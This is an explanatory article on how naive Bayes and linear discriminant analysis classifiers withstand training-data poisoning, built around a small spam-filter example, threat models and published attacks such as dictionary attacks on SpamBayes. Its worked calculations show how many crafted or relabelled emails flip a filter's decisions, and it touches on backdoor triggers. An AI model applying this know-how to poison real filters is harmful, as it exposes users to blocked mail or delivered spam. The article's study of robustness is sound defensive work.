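# Robustness of generative classifiers to training-data poisoning

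## How a generative classifier is fitted and how it decides

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an email or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A generative classifier estimates how common each class is (the class prior) and what the inputs in each class look like (the class-conditional distribution), then combines the two estimates by Bayes' rule. It is called generative because it can also produce artificial examples, by drawing a class at random according to the priors and then drawing an input from that class's distribution. Naive Bayes is the best-known generative classifier. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Maron on sorting documents by subject, and they count spam detection among its first uses on text.

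Both estimates come from labelled training examples, and usually from nothing else. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training examples to alter the trained model's behaviour. A classifier is robust to poisoning to the extent that its predictions stay correct despite it. For naive Bayes and related Gaussian classifiers, one can calculate the effect of poisoning by hand because the estimates are only counts and averages.

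The main alternative is the discriminative classifier, which learns to predict the label directly from the input without modeling the inputs themselves. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared the two approaches, using naive Bayes as the generative classifier and logistic regression as the discriminative one.

### Bayes' rule and the choice of a class

Write x for the input and c for a class. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class once the input is known:

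P(c | x) = P(x | c) × P(c) / P(x)

Here P(c) is the class prior, and P(x | c), the likelihood, is the probability that the class-conditional distribution gives to this particular input. P(x) is the overall probability of the input. It is the same number whichever class is under consideration, so it cannot affect which class comes out on top, and one can drop it. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum and leaves the order of the classes as it was. There is a practical reason for the logarithms too, as Jurafsky and Martin point out: a product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. The decision rule is therefore:

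choose the class c with the largest value of log P(c) + log P(x | c)

With two classes, the decision depends only on the difference between the two sums. This score is positive for one class and negative for the other.

The hard part is P(x | c). A filter that records whether each of 1,000 words is present in an email would need a probability for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no training set could supply that. Naive Bayes gets round the problem by treating the features as independent within each class, so that the likelihood of the whole email is the product of the likelihoods of its parts:

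log P(x | c) = log P(x₁ | c) + log P(x₂ | c) + … + log P(xₙ | c)

Under this assumption, 1,000 numbers per class are enough. The assumption is false for most text because certain words tend to occur together, and the worked example below shows the problem this causes.

### Estimates that come from counting

The standard way to fit these quantities is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed training data most probable. The estimate of a proportion is the proportion in the data, so the class prior is the class's share of the training labels. A set with 3 negative and 2 positive reviews gives priors of 3/5 for negative and 2/5 for positive.

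There are two conventions for estimating word probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin combine all the documents of a class into one long text and compute the fraction of its words that are the word in question. Ng and Jordan use present-or-absent features and compute the fraction of the class's examples that contain the feature. If one email repeats a word ten times, the first method counts all ten occurrences, while the second counts the email once. Jurafsky and Martin report that for sentiment analysis and a number of other text tasks, whether a word occurs seems to matter more than how often.

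Raw proportions fail as probability estimates when a count is zero. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a training set of five film reviews and the test phrase "predictable with no fun". The classifier ignores "with" because the word occurs nowhere in the training set. "Fun" occurs in no negative review, so its estimated probability in the negative class is zero, which makes the whole product zero however strong the other evidence is. "Predictable" and "no" occur in no positive review, so the positive class also scores zero and the classifier cannot choose between the two.

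Smoothing repairs this. Add-one smoothing, also called Laplace smoothing, adds one to every count before the division, and enlarges the denominator so that the probabilities still sum to one. With 14 words of negative text, 9 words of positive text and a vocabulary of 20 distinct words, the probability of "fun" in the negative class becomes (0 + 1)/(14 + 20) instead of zero. The phrase then comes out negative, by a factor of nearly two. For present-or-absent features the formula in Ng and Jordan is

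(examples in the class that contain the feature + l) / (examples in the class + 2l)

where l = 1 is the traditional choice and l = 0 gives back the raw proportion. The effect fades as the counts grow. It is not negligible for rare words, however: 2 emails in 100 becomes 3 in 102, which raises the estimate by almost half.

### A small spam filter

Suppose a training set contains 100 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, and a naive Bayes filter looks at only three words. The last column of the table gives the natural logarithm of the ratio of the legitimate share to the spam share, which is the amount a word adds to the score when it is present.

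| Word | Legitimate emails containing it (of 100) | Spam emails containing it (of 100) | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 40 | 2 | +3.00 |
| agenda | 40 | 2 | +3.00 |
| prize | 2 | 30 | −2.71 |

The classes are equally common, so the prior term is log(100/100) = 0. An email that contains all three words scores 3.00 + 3.00 − 2.71 = +3.28 in favour of legitimate, or odds of about 27 to 1 (the total is computed from unrounded terms).

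The priors add one more term to the sum. If the training set had contained 300 spam emails with the same word shares, the prior term would have been log(100/300) = −1.10, and the same email would have scored +2.18. Add-one smoothing also moves the score towards zero. With the original 200 emails, it lowers the score from +3.28 to +2.89, because the counts of 2 become 3 and the ratios shrink.

The example omits smoothing and counts only the words that are present. A full present-or-absent model also uses missing words as evidence. An email with "prize" but neither "meeting" nor "agenda" scores −2.71 when only present words count, and −3.69 when missing words count too, because both missing words are more common in legitimate mail. The two methods give the same score for an email with all three words.

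The independence assumption can make naive Bayes far too confident. Suppose that "meeting" and "agenda" always occur together, in the same 40 legitimate emails and the same 2 spam emails. The second word then adds no information, and the correct score is 3.00 − 2.71 = +0.29, or odds of about 4 to 3. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and gives odds of 27 to 1. The decision is the same in this case, but a large naive Bayes score is not reliable evidence of a large margin of safety.

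### Estimates that come from averaging

When features are measurements, the usual class-conditional distribution is a Gaussian, the bell curve and its extension to several dimensions. A Gaussian has a mean, which marks its centre, and a covariance matrix, which records how widely each feature spreads and how pairs of features vary together. The maximum-likelihood mean m of a class is the average of its examples. The covariance is an average too, of the products (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ over those examples. (Software often divides by the number of examples minus one, as in the formula that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives in its documentation; for large classes the difference hardly matters.)

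scikit-learn's *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* sets out the two classic classifiers of this type. Quadratic discriminant analysis gives every class its own covariance matrix, and the boundaries between classes are curved. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gives all classes one shared matrix S, which one gets by averaging the products over all the examples, each measured from its own class's mean. The quadratic terms then cancel between classes and the boundaries are straight. Up to a constant, the LDA score of a class is

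log P(c) − ½ (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where m is the mean of class c. The second term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, a distance that takes account of how much each feature normally varies. LDA thus assigns an input to the class with the nearest mean, after an adjustment for the priors.

For example, a spam filter might use a single feature, x, the percentage of capital letters in an email, with a fitted mean of 4 for legitimate mail and 12 for spam, and a shared variance of 16. The score in favour of legitimate mail is then −0.5 × (x − 8), plus the prior term. With equal priors, the boundary is 8, halfway between the means, and an email with 6 per cent capitals scores +1. With three spam emails for every legitimate one, the boundary moves down to about 5.8, so the filter classes more mail as spam.

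Gaussian naive Bayes is quadratic discriminant analysis with diagonal covariance matrices, so that no two features vary together within a class. Ng and Jordan use a version in which the classes also share their variances, which makes it LDA with a diagonal covariance matrix. Bayes' rule also works with other class-conditional distributions, including ones modelled by neural networks.

### Why each class stands mostly alone

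The log joint likelihood of a labelled training set is a sum over examples of log P(label) + log P(input | label). The parameters of the spam distribution appear only in the terms for spam emails, and those of the legitimate distribution only in the terms for legitimate emails, so maximising the total means fitting each class's distribution separately. Adding 50 more spam emails to the training set of the filter above does not change the estimate that 40 per cent of legitimate mail contains "meeting". It does change the spam shares and the priors, since the legitimate class now makes up 100 of 250 emails.

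LDA fits the classes only partly independently. It estimates each mean from that class's examples alone, but it estimates the shared covariance matrix from the examples of every class. An unusual spam email therefore changes how LDA measures distance to the legitimate mean as well as to the spam mean.

A discriminative classifier does not divide into separately fitted parts in this way. Ng, in *CS229 Lecture notes*, gives the example of telling elephants from dogs, where logistic regression looks for a straight line that separates the two groups. A generative classifier would instead describe elephants, describe dogs, and check which description fits the new animal better. For two classes, logistic regression sets the probability of the first class to 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights together to make the correct labels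 probable, and every example affects every adjustment. If "meeting" and "agenda" always occur together, logistic regression can therefore count them as one word's worth of evidence, split between their two weights.

Naive Bayes with present-or-absent features, like logistic regression, scores by a weighted sum plus a constant. The two methods therefore produce rules from the same linear family and differ only in how they set the weights, which makes them fair to compare. Ng and Jordan proved that with unlimited data logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it reaches the best linear rule. With limited data, naive Bayes can do better. Logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features n to get close to its final error, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n.

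The logarithm arises because each word probability is a separate proportion, and the chance that a sample proportion strays far from the true value falls exponentially as the sample grows. A modest increase in data is therefore enough to keep thousands of proportions accurate. The result also requires most inputs to score far enough from zero that small errors in the terms cannot flip the sign, since accurate proportions alone do not guarantee accurate decisions. Ng and Jordan give conditions for this, chiefly that a fair share of the features carry information about the class. They also ran both methods on 15 standard datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each, and the experiments supported the pattern of two regimes. The proofs assume that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test data, which a poisoner deliberately tries to prevent.

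Most predictive AI models are discriminative, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Poisoning and evasion

The same taxonomy separates attacks by when they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, while in evasion, the attacker alters an input after training so that the finished model misclassifies it.

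The spam filter shows the difference between evasion and poisoning. A message that contains "prize" but not "meeting" or "agenda" scores −2.71, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds both of those words, the score rises to +3.28 and the message gets through. This is evasion, which leaves the table unchanged, so the sender has to alter each new message. A poisoner changes the table itself, for instance by getting emails that contain "prize" into the legitimate half of the training set. This moves the log ratio for "prize" towards zero for everyone's mail, so later spam needs fewer added words, or none, to get through.

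## The clean-data assumption and the ways an attacker can break it

The accuracy of the table in the spam filter above depends on the 200 emails used to estimate it. Fitting by counts and averages relies on a clean-data assumption with three parts: the training examples are independent draws from the population that the classifier will sort, their labels are correct, and the classes are as common in the training set as they will be in use. Which estimates fail depends on which part is false.

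If the examples of a class come from the wrong population or copy one another, the class-conditional distribution estimated from them is wrong, even if every label is correct. Suppose one sender contributes 30 nearly identical messages to the spam half of the training data. All 30 are spam, but the classifier counts them as 30 separate pieces of evidence about what spam looks like.

Wrong labels distort more of the model's estimates. A spam email labeled "legitimate" is added to the legitimate word counts and missing from the spam word counts, and the class count behind each prior is off by one. If equal numbers of labels are wrong in each direction, the priors are correct, but both class-conditional distributions are still wrong.

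If only the class shares in the training data are wrong, naive Bayes misestimates only the prior. This is the mildest failure, because anyone who knows the true shares can put them into the formula. LDA's shared covariance matrix will also be weighted towards the over-represented class, which matters only if the classes have different covariances.

Ordinary data also break all three parts of the assumption. People mislabel mail, and the content of legitimate mail changes over the years. But an attacker chooses errors for their effect, so nobody can count on them to cancel out.

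### The choices in a threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli ask the designer to write down the threat model before any test, and then work out the attack a rational attacker would choose. The official classification is the March 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which sorts attacks by stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

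An attacker may add examples, flip the labels of existing ones or alter their features. In spam filtering, adding examples is easiest because anyone can send mail. Flipping labels requires some control over their source, such as a button for reporting spam. Vassilev and colleagues treat control of the labels as a separate capability, and call an attack without it clean-label poisoning. Their example is malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus signatures supply the labels. In their survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) distinguish random flipping, which lowers accuracy across all classes, from flipping aimed at one class. They say the attacker is usually limited to less than 30 per cent of the training data.

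Because a generative classifier fits each class mostly separately, it matters which class receives the poison. Adding an email changes the word frequencies of one class, while flipping a label changes those of two. The poisoned fraction can also differ between a class and the whole training set. If the set contains 100 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, an attacker who controls 10 legitimate emails and no spam controls 10 per cent of the legitimate class but 5 per cent of the whole set.

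An attacker can also choose when to poison the data. Many filters retrain on new mail, and an attacker can wait for that. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, attacked a naive Bayes filter in "train-on-everything" mode, where it retrained on every message and used its own verdict as the label. An attacker then needs only to send mail. When poisoning happens at retraining, the owner can compare the new model with one fitted before the attack. In embedded poisoning, the bad examples are in the original training set, so the owner has no earlier model to use. This is a realistic risk when training on public data, since Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

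An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where he knows the training data, the features and the learning method, through grey-box to black-box, where he knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and watch the results. For spam, the valuable knowledge is about the victim's mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 study of the widely used filter SpamBayes by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, represents this knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in the next legitimate email. The attacker wants the filter to block that email. If he knows nothing and must treat all words alike, his best attack email contains every word, which he can approximate in practice with a dictionary. If he knows the exact text of the coming email, he needs only the words in it. Both results hold because, in SpamBayes, one word's score does not affect another's,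 and raising a word's spam score never lowers the score of a message that contains it.

An attacker can also learn from the filter's feedback. In an earlier experiment, Graham-Cumming added random words to spam, along with a web bug, a remote image that reveals when a message has arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had found a small set of words that could get spam past the filter. This is evasion by the definitions used here, because he did not alter the victim's training data. Much of what people called "Bayesian poisoning" in the 2000s was evasion of this kind, so findings about it are poor evidence about poisoned training sets.

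The attacker may want a general loss of accuracy, one particular wrong prediction, or a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes the prediction for any input that contains it. In the spam filter, an attacker could get a nonsense word into emails that end up in the legitimate half of the training set, and later add the word to his spam. Genuine mail never contains the word, so accuracy on genuine mail would barely change. A backdoor attack requires control of both some training data and the later inputs, which must contain the trigger.

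The standard names for these goals are used inconsistently. In their 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning that degrades the whole model an availability attack, and they call targeted and backdoor poisoning integrity attacks. Nelson and colleagues use the same two words for the direction of the error, so blocked legitimate mail is an availability violation and delivered spam is an integrity violation. If a contractor poisons a filter so that a rival's bid never reaches the client, Nelson and colleagues would count this as an availability attack, while the 2025 taxonomy would class it as an integrity attack.

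### The training set as a mixture

Biggio and colleagues turn a threat model into a probability distribution. They start from the factors of a generative classifier, the class prior P(c) and the class-conditional distribution P(x | c), and add a variable A for each example, which is true if the attacker has manipulated the example and false otherwise. The class-conditional distribution of the training data is then a mixture:

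P(x | c) = P(x | c, A = false) × P(A = false | c) + P(x | c, A = true) × P(A = true | c)

The untouched examples are assumed to keep their original distribution, so P(x | c, A = false) is the clean class-conditional distribution that the classifier is meant to learn. P(x | c, A = true) is the distribution of the attacker's examples, and P(A = true | c) is the poisoned share of class c. The attacker may also change the class priors. Label flipping fits the same formula if c stands for the label in the training set. Spam labeled "legitimate" is then a manipulated part of the legitimate class.

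A classifier fitted in the usual way learns the distribution of the clean and poisoned data combined. If "prize" appears in 2 per cent of clean legitimate emails and in every poisoned email, and 10 per cent of the legitimate class is poison, the estimated share of that class containing the word tends to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 per cent. More data with the same proportion of poison will not help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

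The formula can also be used to build test data. The tester draws a label from P(c), then A from P(A | c), then the input from the clean or the attacked distribution, depending on A. When the attacked distribution has no formula, Biggio and colleagues sample with replacement from a collection of simulated attack examples. Their spam experiment covers evasion, a special case in which the training data stay clean. In its test data, A is true for every spam email and false for every legitimate one.

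This recipe treats the attack examples as independent draws, but an attacker may choose each new example based on the training set so far, including his own earlier additions. For this case, Biggio and colleagues instead draw all the labels and all the values of A first, then fill in the clean inputs, and then construct the attack examples one at a time.

### The contamination assumption

The application usually narrows the attacker's options considerably. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can get email into the victim's training set, and call this the contamination assumption. They also assume that he can write any message body but cannot choose the headers, and that his messages are always labeled as spam in training.

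Nelson and colleagues describe several ways an attacker can get emails into a spam filter's training data. An organisation that retrains on all incoming mail will train on whatever the attacker sends. If people label the training set by hand, they will correctly label the attack emails as spam, and the filter will still train on them. Even if the filter retrains only on its mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that it misclassifies. Nelson and colleagues leave aside the possibility that someone inspects the training data and removes the attack emails.

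If the attacker can add messages only to the spam class, the poisoned share of the legitimate class in the mixture model is zero, and he cannot change the legitimate word shares. He can still cause errors in either direction, because each added message raises the spam share of the words in it and lowers the spam share of every other word. Nelson and colleagues used the first effect. They sent attack emails full of ordinary words and found that controlling 1 per cent of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes useless. Graham-Cumming used the second, sending messages whose body was a single random eight-letter word so that typical spam words became rarer in the spam class. He needed a hundred such messages for every real spam email to get about 3 per cent of the spam through.

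The figure of 1 per cent is a share of messages, and the attack emails were very long. When the attacker had 2 per cent of the messages, his emails contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the original mail together, depending on the word list he used, so they made up more than 85 per cent of all the words. The share of words is the relevant figure for a version of naive Bayes that pools all the words of a class into one long text.

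### Random noise, Huber contamination and an attacker who sees the data

Robustness results differ in how much freedom they assume the attacker has. Random label noise allows the least, because each label flips with a fixed probability regardless of what the email contains. If the two classes are equally common and their labels flip at the same rate, below one half, the noise moves every word's log ratio towards zero but cannot reverse its sign.

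Huber's 1964 contamination model allows arbitrary bad examples but fixes their share. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) writes the model as (1 − η)D + ηE, where D is the true distribution, η is the contaminated share and E is any distribution the attacker chooses. Applied to one class, this is the same mixture as that of Biggio and colleagues, with η as the poisoned share. The attacker must choose E before the sample is drawn, and the bad examples are drawn independently from E.

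An adaptive attacker looks at the sample before corrupting it. In the additive version, he then adds points until they make up a share η of the total, so with 1,000 genuine examples and η at 10 per cent he may add 111. This is what security researchers commonly mean by data poisoning. In a stronger version, which *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) calls strong contamination, he may also overwrite genuine examples. Seeing the data helps him in the small filter, where only 2 of the 100 spam emails contain "meeting". If he may overwrite two spam emails after looking at them, he can remove the word from the spam class. If he has to choose the two positions before seeing the data, he has about a 4 per cent chance of overwriting even one email that contains the word.

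*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* proves that the adaptive attacker's advantage is limited when the attack consists of adding points. Anyone with a method that withstands Huber contamination can turn it into one that withstands the adaptive attacker, with at most a polynomial increase in data and computation. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves an equivalence that also covers overwritten examples.

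In these theorems, a new method withstands the adaptive attacker, and the original may still fail. The 2021 paper gives the example of a test that accepts a series of coin flips if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With a large sample, an attacker who commits in advance can barely change how often the test accepts, while one who sees the flips can change it completely. The new method may also need much more data, since a polynomial increase can be large. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* reports sharp separations between the two kinds of attacker in the amount of data needed to test a distribution's mean. For the simpler problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that the two kinds require comparable amounts of data after rescaling the contaminated share.

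In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove a more pessimistic result about single predictions. Their attacker sees all m training examples and replaces some of them with other correctly labelled examples. For any learning method, replacing roughly √m examples is enough to make an error on a chosen input almost certain. For 10,000 examples, that is on the order of 100, or 1 per cent, ignoring logarithmic factors. In earlier attacks of this type, the attacker had to act without knowing later examples, and raised the error only in proportion to the share of examples they controlled.

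The theorem applies only if clean training data could already produce the error, through an unlucky sample, with probability at least one over a polynomial in m. For an input far from the boundary of a naive Bayes classifier, that probability can shrink exponentially as the training set grows, in which case the theorem does not apply. The theorem also proves only that harmful replacements exist and does not give a practical method for finding them.

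### Attempts on Gmail's filter

Spammers have tried to poison the training data of at least one deployed filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) reports that advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to skew the Gmail filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

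In the terms above, this is label flipping at retraining, meant to get spam delivered. Nelson and colleagues ruled out such attacks by assuming that the attacker's mail is always labelled as spam. They had warned that attack emails labelled as legitimate could enable more powerful attacks, and the spammers here were trying to obtain such labels.

The Gmail case is evidence that attackers try to poison training data, but it is weak evidence about how a generative classifier would fare, because Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other techniques. Bursztein gives no figure for any spam that got through as a result. Vassilev and colleagues give a different account, in which large-scale efforts against the Gmail filter date from around 2016 and attackers sent millions of emails to poison it, though they may be describing a separate campaign.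 Their other real-world cases are VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. All of these systems kept learning from new data after release, and the attackers used that data to poison them.

### What a robustness claim must specify

A statement such as "the filter tolerates 5 per cent poisoning" can be true of one attacker and false of another. To be testable, it has to give:

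- what the attacker may do: add examples, overwrite them, flip labels or alter features
- the poisoned share, with its unit (emails or words) and its base (one class or the whole training set)
- which classes the attacker can reach, and whether he can change their priors
- when the poison arrives, and whether any data or earlier model is known to be clean
- what the attacker knows, including whether he sees the training set and the defence before he acts
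- which failure counts: lower accuracy overall, more errors in one class, one wrong prediction or a working backdoor

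## Calculating how poisoned examples move the estimates and the decision

A naive Bayes score is a sum of logarithms of shares, and an LDA score depends on averages, so one can calculate a poisoned example's effect on each part and add up the results. Suppose an attacker wants the small spam filter from earlier, fitted on 100 legitimate and 100 spam emails, to block a legitimate email that mentions "meeting", "agenda" and "prize". The clean filter gives this email a score of +3.28 in favour of legitimate. The attacker sends ten emails that contain "meeting" and "agenda" but not "prize", which enter the training set labelled "spam". These ten emails make up 9.1 per cent of the spam class (10 of 110) and 4.8 per cent of the whole training set (10 of 210).

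### Priors

If a class has N examples and the attacker adds M more, the log prior ratio moves by log(1 + M/N) in favour of that class. Here it goes from log(100/100) = 0 to log(100/110) = −0.10. Flipping labels moves the ratio about twice as far, because one class shrinks while the other grows. For example, relabelling ten legitimate emails as spam gives log(90/110) = −0.20.

The logarithm makes the prior a poor target for a small attack. If the attacker added ordinary spam, with the usual share of each word, only the prior would change. To overturn a score of +3.28, or odds of about 27 to 1, he would have to add more than 2,500 emails to make the spam class about 27 times as large as the legitimate one.

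### Word probabilities

Ten emails are enough if they contain the right words. By the mixture formula of Biggio and colleagues, the fitted share is a weighted average. With ε for the poisoned share of the class,

fitted share = (1 − ε) × clean share + ε × share in the poison

For "meeting" in the spam class, the estimated share becomes 0.909 × 2% + 0.091 × 100% = 10.9%. The legitimate share is still 40%, so the word's evidence falls from log(40/2) = 3.00 to log(40/10.9) = 1.30. The evidence from "agenda" falls by the same amount.

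| Term | Clean filter | After ten poisoned emails |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| meeting | +3.00 | +1.30 |
| agenda | +3.00 | +1.30 |
| prize | −2.71 | −2.61 |
| Total | +3.28 | −0.11 |

The total is now negative, so the filter blocks the email. (Totals come from unrounded terms.) The attack affects legitimate mail that already had some evidence against it. An email with "meeting" and "agenda" but no "prize" still scores +2.50 if we count only the words present.

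The change in a word's log share depends on the ratio of its new share to its old one, so poisoning changes it most for rare words. If every poisoned email contains a word, the same ten emails raise its log share in spam by 1.70 when the clean share is 2 per cent, by 0.19 when it is 30 per cent and by 0.06 when it is 60 per cent. The words that best identify legitimate mail are usually rare in spam, so they are also the easiest for an attacker to weaken as evidence.

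The effect on a whole email fits in one formula. Let n be the number of clean spam emails that contain a given word. Adding M spam-labelled emails with the word multiplies its count by 1 + M/n, while the size of the spam class grows by a factor of 1 + M/N. For an incoming email with k of the filter's words, counting only the words present, the score in favour of legitimate changes by

(k − 1) × log(1 + M/N) − the sum of log(1 + M/n) over those words that the poison contains

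The class size appears k times in the word shares and once, with the opposite sign, in the prior. In the example, k = 3 and two of the words have n = 2, so the change is 2 × 0.095 − 2 × 1.79 = −3.39. The formula depends only on the ratios M/N and M/n, so a filter trained on a hundred times as much mail is equally vulnerable to the same poisoned share, but the attacker has to send a thousand emails instead of ten.

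Each targeted word adds its own loss, and one poisoned email can contain many targeted words, which is why the dictionary attack works so well. Leaving a word out of the poisoned emails has a much smaller effect. Its log share falls by log(1 + M/N), or 0.10 for the ten emails, however common the word is.

Label flipping does more damage per email because it changes the word shares in both classes. If the attacker relabels as spam ten of the existing legitimate emails that contain "meeting" and "agenda" but not "prize", the share of legitimate emails containing each of the first two words drops to 30 in 90, while the share of spam emails containing each rises to 12 in 110. The email's score then falls to −0.47 instead of −0.11.

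Smoothing reduces the effect of poisoning. With add-one smoothing, the ten added emails lower the score from +2.89 to +0.15, which is still just on the legitimate side. The amount of smoothing matters a great deal for words that have never appeared in the spam class. One poisoned occurrence of such a word doubles its smoothed count from 1 to 2, which lowers the score by about 0.69. If the filter adds only a millionth of a count to each word, the same occurrence multiplies the count by a million and lowers the score by 13.8.

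### Why word-count models weight poison by words

The filter so far records only whether a word is present. The weighted average also holds for models that count words, which the Stanford NLP Group's *The Bernoulli model* calls multinomial. In those models, ε is the poison's share of the words in the class.

Suppose the 100 genuine spam emails have 50 words each and the attacker's ten emails have 500 words each. The attacker then controls 9.1 per cent of the spam emails but half of the words. If "agenda" makes up 0.1 per cent of the genuine spam text and 2 per cent of the poison, its fitted share rises to 1.05 per cent, and the logarithm of that share rises by 2.35. If the attack emails had only 50 words each, the logarithm would rise by 1.00. The prior is based on the number of emails, so it moves by 0.10 in either case. In the present-or-absent model, longer emails help the attacker only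 because they have room for more distinct words.

A shift in a word's probability also affects the decision more in a word-count model, because the model adds the word's log probability once per occurrence. If an email contains "agenda" three times, its score drops by 3 × 2.35 = 7.05.

The same weighting makes very short poison inefficient. If genuine spam averages 100 words, a hundred one-word messages add only as many words as one spam email. Sending a hundred for each real spam email therefore only halves the shares of typical spam words. This moves the log-odds 0.69 in the spammer's favor for each occurrence of such a word, while the change in the prior moves them 4.6 against him. If Graham-Cumming's filter counted words and took its priors from message counts, this would help to explain why his flood of one-word messages got so little spam through.

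Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) study a more efficient attack in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes*. Their attacker sends mail from an address already known for spam, so that the filter's owner will label it as spam, and draws each word at random from the filter's model of legitimate mail. The attacker also matches the length of each attack email to that of a genuine spam email, so the poison's share of the words is about the same as its share of the emails.

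The weighted average limits how much evidence a word can provide for the legitimate class after this attack. Let h be a word's share in legitimate mail and s its share in clean spam. The fitted spam share is (1 − ε)s + εh, which is at least εh, so each occurrence of the word can add at most log(1/ε) to the log-odds of legitimate, however strong its evidence was before. Miller and colleagues start with 7,977 genuine spam emails and 8,000 legitimate ones, and add up to 100,000 attack emails. With all 100,000 added, ε is about 93 per cent and the limit is 0.08 per occurrence. If the priors come from the training counts, the prior term is −2.60, and an email needs at least 34 occurrences of legitimate-looking words to cancel it. The prior therefore does matter when attack emails greatly outnumber genuine ones.

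Words typical of spam keep more of their weight. A word 15 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, such as "prize" in the small filter, still counts 0.71 against an email after the largest attack, down from 2.71. The attack therefore biases the filter towards blocking even if the owner sets the priors correctly.

Under this attack the fitted spam share always lies between s and h, so a word's evidence shrinks but never changes sign. Miller and colleagues also describe a stronger version that uses only the words more common in legitimate mail than in spam, 8,645 of the 19,080 in their dictionary. If those words make up a fraction H of legitimate text, each is 1/H times as common in the poison as in legitimate mail. The limit on its evidence becomes log(H/ε), which is negative once ε exceeds H, so every word that used to count as evidence of legitimate mail then counts as evidence of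 spam.

### Gaussian means

Word shares at least stay between 0 and 1. A mean has no such bounds. If a share ε of the examples labelled with a class sits at a point z, the class mean m becomes

(1 − ε) × m + ε × z

Suppose two classes have a single feature, with means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Both priors are fixed at one half, so the LDA boundary is midway between the means, at 2. Each class has an error rate of 2.3 per cent, the chance that a normal variable falls more than two standard deviations to one side of its mean.

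If 5 per cent of the examples labelled as the first class sit at 40, that class's estimated mean moves from 0 to 0.05 × 40 = 2, and the boundary moves from 2 to 3. The second class's centre is then only one standard deviation from the boundary, so its error rises from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent. The first class's error falls to 0.1 per cent.

Fewer poisoned examples can move the mean by the same amount if they lie further away. A single example at 2,000 among 1,000 examples labelled as the first class also moves the mean by 2. If the 5 per cent sat at 80, the two fitted means would coincide. If they sat further out, the first class's fitted mean would exceed the second's, and LDA would assign large values to the first class and small ones to the second. A median would hardly move in any of these cases.

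Poisoned examples that resemble genuine data do much less damage by shifting the mean. If the 5 per cent sat at 4, in the middle of the second class, the first mean would move to 0.2 and the boundary to 2.1, and the second class's error would rise to 2.9 per cent. The permitted range of a feature therefore limits the damage. In the earlier filter based on the percentage of capital letters, legitimate mail had a mean of 4, spam had a mean of 12, and both had a standard deviation of 4. No email can exceed 100 per cent capitals. If 5 per cent of the emails labelled legitimate are all capitals, the legitimate mean rises to 8.8, the boundary moves from 8 to 10.4, and the share of spam that gets through rises from 15.9 to 34.5 per cent.

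Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, prove a related result for linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which is used in support vector machines. On Gaussian data, these classifiers can resist poisoning when the classes are far apart with low variance and the set of points the attacker may add is small. The proof does not cover LDA, but the same quantities appear in the example. The range of the feature limits how far the boundary can move, and the gap between the classes and their spread determine how many errors the move causes.

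### The shared variance

Fixed equal priors hide another effect of the outliers. The variance of a mixture is the average of the variances of its parts plus a term for the distance between their centres. For the poisoned first class it is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 40² ≈ 77

LDA averages this with the second class's variance of 1 and gets a shared variance v of about 40. In one dimension the LDA boundary lies at

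(m₁ + m₂)/2 + v × log(P₁/P₂) / (m₂ − m₁)

where m₁ < m₂ are the fitted means and P₁ and P₂ the priors. With equal priors the logarithm is zero and the variance drops out.

Suppose instead that LDA estimates the priors from counts, with 1,000 genuine examples in each class and 53 poisoned ones at 40. The log prior ratio is log(1,053/1,000), only about 0.05. With the poisoned means but the clean variance of 1, this ratio would move the boundary by less than 0.03. With the poisoned variance of 40, it moves the boundary by about 1, from 3 to about 4, and LDA misclassifies roughly half of the second class. The inflated variance reduces the weight LDA gives the feature, so a slight difference in the priors has a much larger effect on the boundary.

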